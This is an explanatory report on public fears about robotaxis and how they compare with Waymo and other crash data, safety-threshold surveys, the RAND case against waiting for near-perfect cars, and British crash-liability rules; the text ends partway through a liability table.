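In its May 2026 poll, YouGov asked Americans what disadvantages a driverless taxi has compared with one driven by a person. Respondents could choose more than one. Technical malfunctions and job losses for drivers were the most common answers, at 59% each, followed by difficulty handling unexpected situations (53%), lack of human assistance (49%) and limited ability to adjust the route (36%).

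A malfunction is a breakdown, such as a sensor failing at high speed. A car in perfect working order can still mishandle an unexpected situation, for example when a police officer waves traffic through a red light and the software misreads the gesture. The last two answers are partly about control, because a passenger who sees trouble coming has no driver to warn.

YouGov also asked how safe people would feel inside and outside the cars.

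| Situation | Would feel safe | Would feel unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger in a driverless car | 29% | 61% |
| Passenger in a car driven by a person | 81% | 12% |
| Driver in a city with driverless cars | 31% | 58% |
| Driver in a city without them | 69% | 21% |
| Pedestrian in a city with driverless cars | 27% | 62% |
| Pedestrian in a city without them | 65% | 26% |

People feel about as unsafe walking near self-driving cars as riding in them. Refusing to ride in robotaxis therefore doesn't remove the fear, which may be one reason some people want to keep them out of town.

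When YouGov asked which is currently safer to ride in, 65% chose a car driven by an average person and 7% chose a driverless car. When the alternative was a car they drove themselves, 72% chose their own driving and 8% chose the driverless car. Many people overrate their own driving, but the small gap between 65% and 72% suggests that this adds only a little to their distrust of driverless cars.

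Opinion about the future is much less one-sided. Thirty-four percent think widespread driverless cars would increase the number of people killed or injured in traffic, 21% think they would decrease it, and 29% are not sure. Asked which will be safer 50 years from now, 34% say a car with an average driver and 30% say a driverless one. More people think driverless cars have become safer over the past five years (38%) than less safe (22%). Much of the fear seems to be that the technology isn't ready yet.

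*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026), a local news report, describes a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where robotaxis already run. Between February and May 2026, only 9% of those surveyed considered cars such as Waymo's safe from crashes, the lowest rating for any way of getting around in the survey. But more people rated robotaxis safe or very safe from harassment and crime (23%) than an Uber or Lyft with a driver (17%). Among women, the figures were 21% and 13%.

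So some people think having no driver protects them from one danger but exposes them to another. The 9% figure doesn't mean the other 91% think the cars are unsafe. Some may have chosen a middle answer or had no view, and only 5% had used a robotaxi in the previous year. The researchers also couldn't tell whether people distrusted Waymo's technology or expected other drivers to react badly to it.

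### How to compare a robotaxi with a human driver

Comparing raw crash counts would make robotaxis look far more dangerous than they are, because their crashes are more likely to be reported than those of human drivers. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, has required companies to report their automated cars' crashes. Until the rules changed in 2025, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot counted. Human drivers generally have to tell the police only if somebody is hurt or the damage exceeds about $1,000, and many fail to do so even then. Around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

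Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by American insurers, collected the reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies had filed from 2021 to 2024. They removed hundreds of duplicates, then dropped incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or no real crash had happened, which left 736 crashes. They then judged which of these a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted a crash in which an airbag went off as reportable, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene.

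Only 22% of the crashes passed this test. Waymo's cars were in 89 of them, 64 with nobody driving, and the company's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles over the period. Its rate was therefore

64 crashes / 50 million miles = 1.28 crashes per million miles

Human drivers in the same places and years had 4.06 crashes per million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction is

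1 − (1.28 / 4.06) = 68%

Waymo had 64 crashes, compared with the 203 it would have had at the human rate. Because 64 is a fairly small number, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 60% to 76%, allowing for chance alone. The researchers' judgement about which crashes were worth reporting adds some doubt, but it could hardly account for the whole difference, because they would have had to leave out about 140 crashes by mistake.

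A robotaxi company's records count crashes involving its own cars, so they should be compared with the number of human-driven cars that crash per mile, not the number of crashes per mile. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the national number of crashes by the national mileage would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

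### What the crash record shows

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, using methods it has described in peer-reviewed papers. It limits the human crash data to the counties where it operates, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It then compares crashes of the same severity. The results below cover the 220.6 million miles its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel by March 2026.

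| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |

The percentages come from unrounded rates. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 50 crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance, 47 more than its own cars had. An update in September 2026 extended the data to June, for a total of more than 270 million miles. Waymo put the reductions at 82% for injury crashes and 95% for crashes with a serious injury or death.

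The human rate of 3.91 injury crashes per million miles is adjusted upward because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be 2.66 (3.91 × 0.68), and Waymo's rate would still be 73% lower. Waymo did not adjust the human rates for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries.

*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some critics consider the data incomplete. One difficulty is that robotaxis sometimes drive empty, with no passengers to injure. Waymo answers that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injury crashes. That is a good answer, but it does less to address another objection, that people crash more late at night and the available mileage figures aren't broken down by hour. The comparison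 with human drivers would make Waymo's cars look too safe if they do an unusually large share of their driving in safer hours, and not safe enough if they do an unusually large share late at night.

The San Francisco results are the hardest to explain. IIHS found that Waymo had only 35% fewer crashes than human drivers there, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. Yet Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, its best result anywhere except for serious injuries. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the smaller difference in the IIHS figures may reflect inconsistent police reporting. IIHS counted any Waymo crash that should have been reported, but counted human crashes only if they were in police data. Human drivers would therefore look safer than they are in a city where police record fewer minor crashes. This would also explain why the difference is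 larger for injury crashes, which police are more likely to record.

The remaining crashes are mostly rear-end collisions. Waymo estimates that over its first 220.6 million miles, human drivers would have had 340 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, while its own cars had 13. For rear-end injury crashes, it estimates that human drivers would have had 139, while its own cars had 73. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the IIHS announcement, found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Many of the remaining injury crashes are therefore probably caused by human drivers hitting Waymo's cars from behind.

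Insurance claims provide a separate check because they don't depend on police reports. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies. In the first, covering 3.8 million miles, property damage claims were 76% less frequent than for human drivers, and there were no injury claims. The second covered more than 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims. It also compared Waymo with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than the average car on the road. Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims, so newer vehicles explain very little of its advantage.

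The human figures include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a careful person may well be safer than average. But to match Waymo's rate of injury crashes, a driver's rate would have to be less than a fifth of the average (0.71 / 3.91 = 0.18). Some of the 72% who trust their own driving more may manage that, but probably not most of them.

### Deaths and other gaps in the data

Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles for a separate comparison of deaths. Rafe and Das cite an estimate of 36,640 traffic deaths in the United States in 2025, and Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year. That is about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, so average driving would produce about three deaths in the 270 million miles Waymo had covered by June 2026. If Waymo's cars were as deadly as average driving, there would still be about a one in five chance of one death or none over that distance.

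The expected number could be higher or lower, because the national rate includes freeways and country roads. Waymo's crash comparison leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) noted that the company's cars drive only on urban roads it has mapped in advance. The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and replaced the drivers involved with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. But a simulation can only test situations that its makers know how to simulate, so it provides little evidence about the unforeseen ones that people worry about.

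Outsiders cannot calculate a similar rate for other companies' cars, because companies have to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage. The institute counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but whether those records are good depends on how far the cars had driven. Waymo's record is no guide to other companies' cars, which use different sensors, software and rules about when a car is ready for the road. It is no guide to Level 2 cars either, because a bored human supervisor adds different risks.

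A low crash rate doesn't rule out serious faults, as recalls have shown. In May 2025 Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars because their software could let them hit gates, chains and similar barriers. That October NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus. The school district in Austin reported about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, several of them after the company had updated its software to prevent this. In December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars over the problem. Waymo carried out both recalls by updating the cars' software, without bringing them in for repair.

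In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened another investigation. Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and that the car had braked from 17 to below 6 miles an hour before the impact.

The school bus incidents give some support to the fear of unexpected situations. Unlike one driver's mistake, a fault in Waymo's software can affect every car in the fleet until engineers correct it. The average crash rate is still the better guide to the risk of a single ride, but it is based on past rides, and a bad update could change the risk quickly. IIHS worries about this too, and warned that the present reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

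### Why people's beliefs differ from the record

Few people have direct knowledge of how self-driving cars behave. In YouGov's poll, 59% said there were no driverless taxis in their city or town, and another 22% didn't know. Even regular passengers would struggle to judge the cars' safety from experience, because crashes are rare. Someone who travels 13,000 miles a year would be in an injury crash about once every 20 years at the rate for human drivers in Waymo's cities, and about once every 108 years at Waymo's rate. After a few months of rides, Waymo's cars and human-driven ones would feel equally safe. People therefore have to rely on statistics, which they may never have seen and which come from a company with an obvious interest in the result.

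Risk research offers another explanation. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, draw on the work of the psychologist Paul Slovic, who found that perceived risk depends on more than how many people a hazard kills. A hazard seems worse when it is new, when people feel they can't control it, and when they dread the way it might harm them. AI is new and hard for an ordinary person to control. Driving is dangerous too, but people have done it for decades and control the car themselves.

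Rafe and colleagues also sorted 5,255 Americans into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI. The largest group (42.8%) was concerned but pragmatic, and another 29.1% were extremely alarmed. The more worried a group was about AI, the more serious it thought ordinary driving hazards such as speeding. How people rated AI against human drivers depended more on trust than on concern, so someone who worries a lot about AI can still think it drives well if they trust the people who build and oversee it.

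Rafe and Das review earlier research which found that people feel more moral outrage when a machine causes harm than when a human causes the same harm, and that they prefer a human to be in charge even when the outcome is identical. These attitudes affect both how safe people think self-driving cars are and how safe they want them to be.

News coverage probably widens the gap. About 100 people die on American roads on an average day, and most of these deaths get little attention outside the local area. A robotaxi that injures one child makes national news. The crashes that robotaxis avoid get no coverage because nobody can identify them individually. Waymo's estimate of 841 fewer injury crashes by June 2026 is a difference between two totals.

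Still, the pollsters asked about "a driverless car" without naming a company. Someone who pictured a Tesla in driver-assistance mode, or a new firm's first prototype, could call it less safe than an average driver without contradicting Waymo's data. The conflict is clearest in Los Angeles, where the survey named Waymo as an example. IIHS found 71% fewer crashes there, but only 9% of residents rated the cars safe from crashes.

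### What a publicised crash does to opinion

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel, but the car was driving itself. Five days later a Tesla on Autopilot, a Level 2 system, hit a barrier in California, killing its driver. The share of Twitter posts about self-driving cars that were negative rose from 14% before the two crashes to 46% after them, according to an analysis reviewed in *Public attitude towards autonomous vehicles before and after crashes* (Othman, 2022).

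Posts on Twitter are a poor measure of public opinion. Twitter users were richer, better educated and more often male than Americans in general, and many of the posts linked to news stories. Software that scores the emotion in a post may mark "self-driving car kills pedestrian" as negative, whatever the person sharing it thinks of the cars. AAA's polls of American drivers are better evidence, and they show a smaller change. The share who were afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, and was still 71% in January 2019. The polls can't separate the effects of the Uber death, the Tesla crash and later news.

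A crash involving one company's car can also damage the reputation of its competitors, even those with good records. Othman describes a study of Chinese social media before and after a fatal crash in August 2021 involving a car made by NIO. Negative posts rose from 29% to 47%, and positive posts about Tesla fell from 32% to 23%, although Tesla was not involved in the crash.

Othman tried to measure directly how reading about crashes affects attitudes, surveying 5,880 Americans between February and June 2022. They rated their interest in, trust in and concern about self-driving cars from 1 to 5, read about nine crashes ranging from minor damage to deaths, and then answered the same questions again. Average trust fell from 3.22 to 2.91, and concern rose from 3.54 to 3.78. Trust fell most among people who knew least about the technology.

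| Knowledge of self-driving cars | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3.78 | 3.63 |
| Limited | 3.07 | 2.72 |
| None | 2.85 | 2.31 |

The change was too small to be statistically significant among people with strong knowledge. Othman concludes that educating the public would protect acceptance, but the survey doesn't show this. People who like self-driving cars are more likely to read about them, so their enthusiasm may explain both their knowledge and their steadier trust.

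The survey probably exaggerates how much crashes generally affect trust. It had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without reading about crashes, and it described nine failures without saying how many miles the cars had driven safely. Respondents answered again immediately after reading, and could easily guess what the researchers expected. Even so, trust fell by only about a third of a point. About 60% of respondents had already heard of such crashes, and they started out slightly more positive about the cars than the others, so knowing about crashes hadn't turned them against the technology.

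On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

National opinion hardly changed after the Cruise crash in San Francisco in October 2023. AAA found 68% of drivers afraid of self-driving cars in January 2023 and 66% a year later. In YouGov's polls, more Americans were willing to ride in one in late 2024 than in September 2023. Support may have dropped and recovered between polls, and opinion may have changed more in San Francisco than elsewhere. But AAA recorded a 13-point rise in fear between 2022 and 2023, before the crash, so a single dramatic event isn't the only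 thing that can alarm people.

National polls also changed little after the school-bus recall and the Santa Monica crash. Willingness to ride fell slightly between YouGov's polls of late 2024 and May 2026, but the fall could be due to chance. The polls suggest that a shocking crash can raise fear by perhaps ten points when the technology is new to people, and by much less once they have a settled view. For Cruise, the response of regulators and its parent company did more damage than any change in public opinion.

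### Pedestrians, cyclists and worry about human drivers

People outside the car did not choose to take the risk and have no seat belt or airbag. YouGov asked which would be safer to encounter while crossing at a crosswalk, and 61% chose a car driven by an average person, while 11% chose a driverless car. This preference for a human driver is slightly weaker than in the result for passengers.

Over their first 220.6 million miles, Waymo's cars were in 6 crashes that injured a pedestrian and 9 that injured a cyclist. The company would expect human drivers to have 81 and 56 such crashes over the same distance. The reductions have held up as the mileage has grown. According to Waymo, a paper covering 56.7 million miles found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 82% fewer with injured cyclists. By June 2026, after more than 270 million miles, the figures were 93% and 86%.

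People who walk and cycle near self-driving cars may be less afraid of them than the general public. In *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bedekar (2025) analysed a survey of pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh from spring 2021, when companies were testing the cars there. Bedekar puts the sample at more than 1,200, but the breakdown by familiarity with technology covers 787 people. Their average safety rating works out at about 3.7 out of 5. Among car owners, the average ranged from 2.8 for those with no familiarity to 4.0 for those extremely familiar. In every age group, people who had cycled on the same roads as self-driving cars gave them higher safety ratings than people who had not.

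Sharing the road with the cars may reassure people, but the ratings have other possible explanations. Frightened cyclists could have avoided the streets where the cars were being tested, and people interested in technology were probably more likely to answer the survey. The ratings also date from before Pittsburgh's residents could have heard of the Cruise crash.

Fear of human drivers is another possible reason for cyclists to welcome self-driving cars, but it does not seem to make people in general keener on them. In Rafe and Das's study, worry about human drivers made almost no difference to how the 5,410 respondents rated AI as a driver. The study measured worry by combining ratings of six local problems, including speeding, drunk driving and danger to cyclists and pedestrians, and respondents rated AI on a scale from 1 to 4.

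A one-unit rise in worry went with a rating 0.037 points higher directly, and 0.025 points lower through a worse attitude to AI in general. The net effect was

0.037 − 0.025 = 0.012 points

That is too small to distinguish from zero, and would hardly matter on a four-point scale even if it were real. People's general attitude to AI predicted the rating far better than their concern about local driving did. Reminding people how badly humans drive is therefore unlikely to win many of them over, because those who see the most danger on the road also tend to see more danger in AI.

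## How much safer than human drivers people want the cars to be

A self-driving car can be safer than the average driver and still not be safe enough for most people. Survey respondents in China and South Korea in effect wanted such cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers, which means 75 to 80% fewer deaths. Americans also ask for large improvements, but the size depends heavily on the question they are asked.

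### Working out a threshold from accepted risks

Few people could say offhand what death rate they would tolerate, so Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, had 499 people in China accept or reject specific risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. About half, chosen at random, judged the risks of human drivers, and the rest judged those of self-driving cars. Nobody compared the two directly, so respondents couldn't just state a preference for human drivers.

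The researchers calculated the share of people who found each risk "easy to accept" or "fully accept". They fitted a line to these shares, with risk on a logarithmic scale, and used it to estimate the risk that a given share of people would accept. In an interview published as *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, they called their result "not conclusive" and hoped to repeat the survey in other countries.

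Liu, Wang and Vincent (2020), in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, did so with 549 South Koreans, whom interviewers approached in places such as parks and shopping malls. Respondents first read the actual figures for road deaths and injuries. For deaths, the fitted Korean lines were

human drivers: acceptance = −0.121 × ln(risk) − 0.891

self-driving cars: acceptance = −0.096 × ln(risk) − 0.752

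Acceptance is a share between 0 and 1, and risk is the yearly chance of dying in a crash. To find the risk that half the respondents would accept, set acceptance to 0.5 and solve:

human drivers: ln(risk) = −(0.5 + 0.891) / 0.121 = −11.50, or 1.0 death per 100,000 people

self-driving cars: ln(risk) = −(0.5 + 0.752) / 0.096 = −13.04, or 0.22 deaths per 100,000 people

The level of risk that half the Koreans would accept from human drivers is about 4.6 times the level that half would accept from self-driving cars. The table gives the average of this ratio across acceptance rates from 30 to 80%.

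| Type of harm | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

"Four to five times" is therefore a rough summary of the results for deaths, and the figure varies widely with the share of people to be satisfied. Cars would have to be 3.0 times as safe as human drivers to satisfy 30% of the Korean respondents and 8.7 times as safe to satisfy 80%. Some of the higher figures are extrapolated beyond the risks people rated. The fitted line predicts that 80% of the Chinese respondents would accept self-driving cars at a risk of one death per 133 million people a year, but the lowest risk anyone rated was one in 10 million.

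As a check, Liu and colleagues asked 120 Koreans about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver, and 137 others about an average human taxi driver. Willingness to ride averaged 5.6 out of 10 for the self-driving taxi and 6.0 for the human driver, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With so few people, though, the true gap could be more than a point. They also didn't ask about taxis two or three times as safe, which might have scored nearly as high.

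### Asking people for a minimum

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, used a YouGov survey to ask 1,745 Americans how much safer than the average human driver a ride-hailing car would have to be before they would ride in it. Respondents answered on a slider, where 50% meant half the average number of crashes and 100% meant none. About half answered for a self-driving car and half for a human driver. Only 11% of respondents would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average.

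Another survey of 896 Americans and an experiment with 1,925 online workers used percentiles instead. On average, people in the experiment wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, but were content with a human driver safer than 68%. These percentiles don't convert into Liu's multiples, because someone who drives more safely than 79% of people might have half the average crash rate or a fifth of it.

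The closest recent equivalents are British. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports a December 2024 survey of 1,000 people by the consultancy DG Cities. The survey compared self-driving cars with a "competent and careful human driver", which is a higher standard than the average driver.

| Safety compared with a competent and careful driver | Would use the car |
|---|---|
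| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

More than half would use a car only slightly safer than a careful driver, which is hard to reconcile with the 11% in the American survey. Nationality may explain some of the difference, but the questions probably matter more. People give up nothing by asking for more safety on a slider, so they may ask for much more than they would actually require before accepting a ride.

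In a second DG Cities survey, in February 2025, almost twice as many people supported introducing self-driving cars widely if that would cut deaths and serious injuries by 10% as supported it if the number would stay the same. A modest safety gain can therefore considerably increase support for allowing the cars.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard, requiring self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes workshops on this standard with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and Norfolk. Most participants thought matching the average driver was not good enough. They accepted "careful and competent" once they understood that it meant better than average, and the share who called it a reasonable benchmark rose from 38% before the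 workshops to 73% afterwards. The participants were not a representative sample, and DG Cities also helped run the workshops, so the findings are not fully independent of its surveys.

### Why people set the bar so high

One explanation is that people compare the car with themselves. If most drivers think they are better than average, a car that only matches the average will seem less safe to them than their own driving. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, found that most American drivers in an online sample rated themselves above average. Most also wanted a self-driving car to be safer than they considered themselves to be before they would feel reasonably safe riding in one, buy one, or allow them on public roads.

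In Shariff and colleagues' first survey, the median respondent thought that 66% of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did. This isn't necessarily overconfidence, because most drivers can be safer than average. *Better Than Whom?* points out that the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. For example, half of all drivers could have 34% of the average crash rate if the other half had 166%. The percentile question in the second survey is better evidence of overconfidence. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers, but only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver.

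People who rated their own driving more highly also demanded safer self-driving cars. But they answered both questions on 100-point sliders, so some may simply tend to choose high numbers. The experiment tested the role of overconfidence better by telling half the participants that people tend to overrate themselves. Their average rating of their own driving fell from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They also became less demanding of human drivers, but not measurably less demanding of self-driving cars. Overconfidence therefore seems to explain little of why people want self-driving cars to be so safe, though a stronger intervention might have had more effect.

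Shariff and colleagues also blame algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software even when it performs as well as a person or better. The term describes the double standard but doesn't explain it. To find the cause, Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a ride with a taxi driver or in a self-driving car, each as safe as the average driver. Trust averaged 6.4 out of 10 for the taxi driver and 5.4 for the car. Fear and dread averaged 4.0 for the taxi driver and 6.3 for the car. Lower trust accounted statistically for much of the students' lower acceptance of the car's risk, while fear accounted for none of it.

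Fear mattered more when people were asked whether they would ride. Among 273 Korean students, willingness to ride was about 1.5 points lower for the self-driving taxi. Fear accounted for 1.2 points of the gap and trust for 0.4, and the small remaining difference favored the self-driving taxi. These figures can't prove cause and effect, but someone may judge the risk of a ride acceptable and still be too frightened to ride.

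People may also judge risks more harshly when somebody else imposes them. In Liu's surveys, the self-driving group were told that such cars would do all everyday driving in future. This left little room to opt out and may have raised how many times safer they wanted the cars to be. But people also wanted a robotaxi to be safer than a taxi with a human driver, and loss of control can't explain that difference because a passenger has no more control over a taxi driver than over a robotaxi. Rafe and Das also cite a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists, who have the least choice about the risk, viewed self-driving cars more favourably than drivers did.

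People also react badly when something meant to protect them causes harm. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing over one with a 1% chance of failing but a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Companies that promote their cars as lifesavers may therefore face more anger after a crash than those that promote convenience.

Many people underestimate how dangerous human driving is. In DG Cities' 2024 survey, respondents guessed on average that 11,402 people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023. The official figure was 29,711. Someone who made the average guess and wanted self-driving cars to halve that number would be asking for about 5,700 casualties, which would require cars 5.2 times as safe as human drivers. Underestimating the danger can't explain Liu's results, because those respondents had read the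 true figures.

### What a fivefold improvement would take to prove

Suppose a regulator required self-driving cars to be five times as safe as human drivers. Americans suffer about 1.1 road deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to reach

1.1 / 5 = 0.22 deaths per 100 million miles

or one death every 455 million miles. A fleet could show this most quickly by driving a long way without killing anyone. If deaths happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of having none is exp(−rate × distance). The fleet needs to drive far enough that a fleet with a death rate of 0.22 would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

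distance = −ln(0.05) / 0.22 = 3.0 / 0.22 = 13.6 hundred million miles

That is 1.36 billion miles, five times as far as Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026. Even proving that a fleet was safer than the average driver would take about 270 million miles without a death.

Most fleets that were safe enough would still fail the longer test. A fleet ten times as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of covering 1.36 billion miles without a death. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the regulator would have to extend the test to almost 9 billion miles and allow up to 12 deaths. Shariff and colleagues point out that companies can't collect that much evidence until large numbers of people are already using the cars.

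Injuries are common enough to give an answer much sooner. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 3.91 injury crashes per million miles, and a fifth of that is 0.78. A fleet would need to drive only about 3.8 million miles without an injury crash to show that its rate was below 0.78. Waymo's rate is already lower, at 0.71. Koopman points out in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that software updates also complicate any test that takes years, because the cars' software will have changed by the end.

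### The case against waiting

If people insist on very safe cars, some may die while waiting for them. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American research institute RAND made this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared introducing cars when they were only 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90% safer.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of its 500 scenarios. In the first, cars 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in the US in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035 and cover 80% of all miles after 40 years, saving 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People adopt them faster, and they cover 80% of miles after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Introducing the cars early saved more lives in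 the short term in most of the 500 scenarios, and in the long term in all of them.

Hardly any of the benefit comes from the first cars. If cars that were 10% safer than human drivers covered 11% of American miles, they would prevent about 1% of road deaths, or some 400 of the 37,000 in 2016. The argument for allowing them early depends on the cars improving as they drive more, and on people continuing to adopt them. RAND's model does not predict either, but calculates deaths from the assumptions its users enter. In the early scenario, the cars are nearly perfect by 2035, five years before they go on sale in the cautious scenario, so waiting predictably results in more deaths.

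Early crashes could also slow adoption. Kalra acknowledged that a backlash could "grind the industry to a halt" and lead to more deaths than any other outcome. She thought the right safety threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Kalra's husband had co-founded a self-driving company, Nuro, though RAND says this had no influence on the work. Cruise's robotaxi business did not survive the aftermath of its San Francisco crash, which gives some support to the worry about a backlash.

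A critic quoted in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, a December 2025 blog post, objects on principle, arguing that a drug company can't excuse deaths in a trial by saying the patients would have died of cancer anyway. The comparison supports careful testing and oversight more than waiting for perfection, because regulators approve drugs that sometimes cause harm.

Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for decades, objects to judging the cars by total deaths alone. The cars could cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but with every victim a child on a school crossing, hit by a car running a red light. Or robotaxi passengers could never die, while the risk to pedestrians triples. Deaths fall in both cases, yet few people would accept the result. Koopman would therefore require, among other things, an average crash rate no worse than that of human drivers, no substantial increase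 in risk for any identifiable group, and respect for traffic law.

These examples are deliberately extreme, and Waymo's record so far doesn't resemble them, since injuries to pedestrians and cyclists have fallen about as much as other injuries. The trouble its cars have had with school buses is closer to Koopman's concern. Koopman would accept a higher average crash rate than most survey respondents would, and sees no reason on that measure to hold the cars back once they match human drivers. Kalra and Groves take a similar position, but Koopman adds conditions, which a fleet could meet without being five times as safe as human drivers.

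### Whether people act on their thresholds

People already live with risks they tell researchers are unacceptable. Half the Koreans in Liu's study would accept no more than 1.0 death per 100,000 people a year from human drivers, but the actual rate was 8.5. In China the actual rate was about 90 times what half the respondents would accept. People there still travel by road, because they need to get to work and the alternatives may be worse. Liu and colleagues likewise distinguish between risks people call acceptable and risks they tolerate for their benefits.

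People might also accept self-driving cars that are less safe than they say they require, if the cars were cheap or convenient. Shariff and colleagues warn that real behaviour may differ substantially from their results, and suggest that an easier commute might win over more people than a promise of safety. Participants in the British workshops said they would want much stronger proof before self-driving cars arrived than after, and one compared this with the trust people now place in planes.

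Meeting a safety threshold does not guarantee acceptance. In the cities where Waymo operates, its injury record already meets a requirement that self-driving cars be five times as safe as human drivers, yet most Americans still say they would not ride in a driverless car. Waymo's passengers, meanwhile, have been riding without proof that its cars are five times less likely than human drivers to kill someone.

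## Who pays and who is blamed after a crash

Courts deciding who should pay for a road crash usually ask whether a driver was careless. When nobody was driving, the company that runs the car, its manufacturer, its owner or an insurer may have to pay. In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 40% of Americans named "liability confusion after accidents" as a drawback of driverless taxis. Taxi passengers have less reason to worry about this than owners of self-driving cars would, because passengers almost never have to pay.

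### How crash victims get paid

Most claims rest on negligence. The injured person has to show that a driver took less care than a reasonable person would, and that this caused the injury. The driver's insurer then normally pays, since nearly all drivers must carry insurance for harm to others.

Software can't be negligent in the legal sense because it isn't a person, and it has no money to pay damages. The victim can still look for a person who was careless, such as a fleet manager who kept a car on the road with a faulty sensor, but the evidence will mostly be in the company's own files.

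Victims can also seek compensation under product liability law. A manufacturer has to pay for injuries caused by a defect in its product, in many cases even if it took reasonable care. The victim still has to prove the defect, and a crash alone doesn't do that, since a self-driving car might brake as hard as physically possible and still hit a child who ran into the road.

A third approach makes an insurer pay first and argue about fault later. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 becomes law* explains that motor insurance traditionally covers people for the harm they do while driving. Britain extended it to harm done by a car driving itself.

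### The same crash for a passenger and an owner

Suppose a self-driving car turns in front of an oncoming car because its software miscalculates the other car's speed. The person in the self-driving car has injuries worth £40,000 in compensation, and the other driver has injuries worth £60,000.

Britain has the clearest rule on who pays. Under section 2 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer is liable when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. If a crash cost another driver £60,000 and the person in the self-driving car £40,000, the insurer would pay the full £100,000 without anyone having to prove a defect. It could then use section 5 to recover the money from anyone else who was liable, such as the manufacturer. If the other driver was speeding and a court found them 25% to blame, the insurer would owe them only £45,000. It would still owe the person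 in the self-driving car £40,000, because the Act also covers accidents that the car only partly caused.

So far, it makes a difference whether the person inside is a robotaxi passenger or the car's owner only if somebody made a mistake before the crash.

| What went wrong | Robotaxi passenger's £40,000 | Private owner's £40,000 |
|---|---|---|
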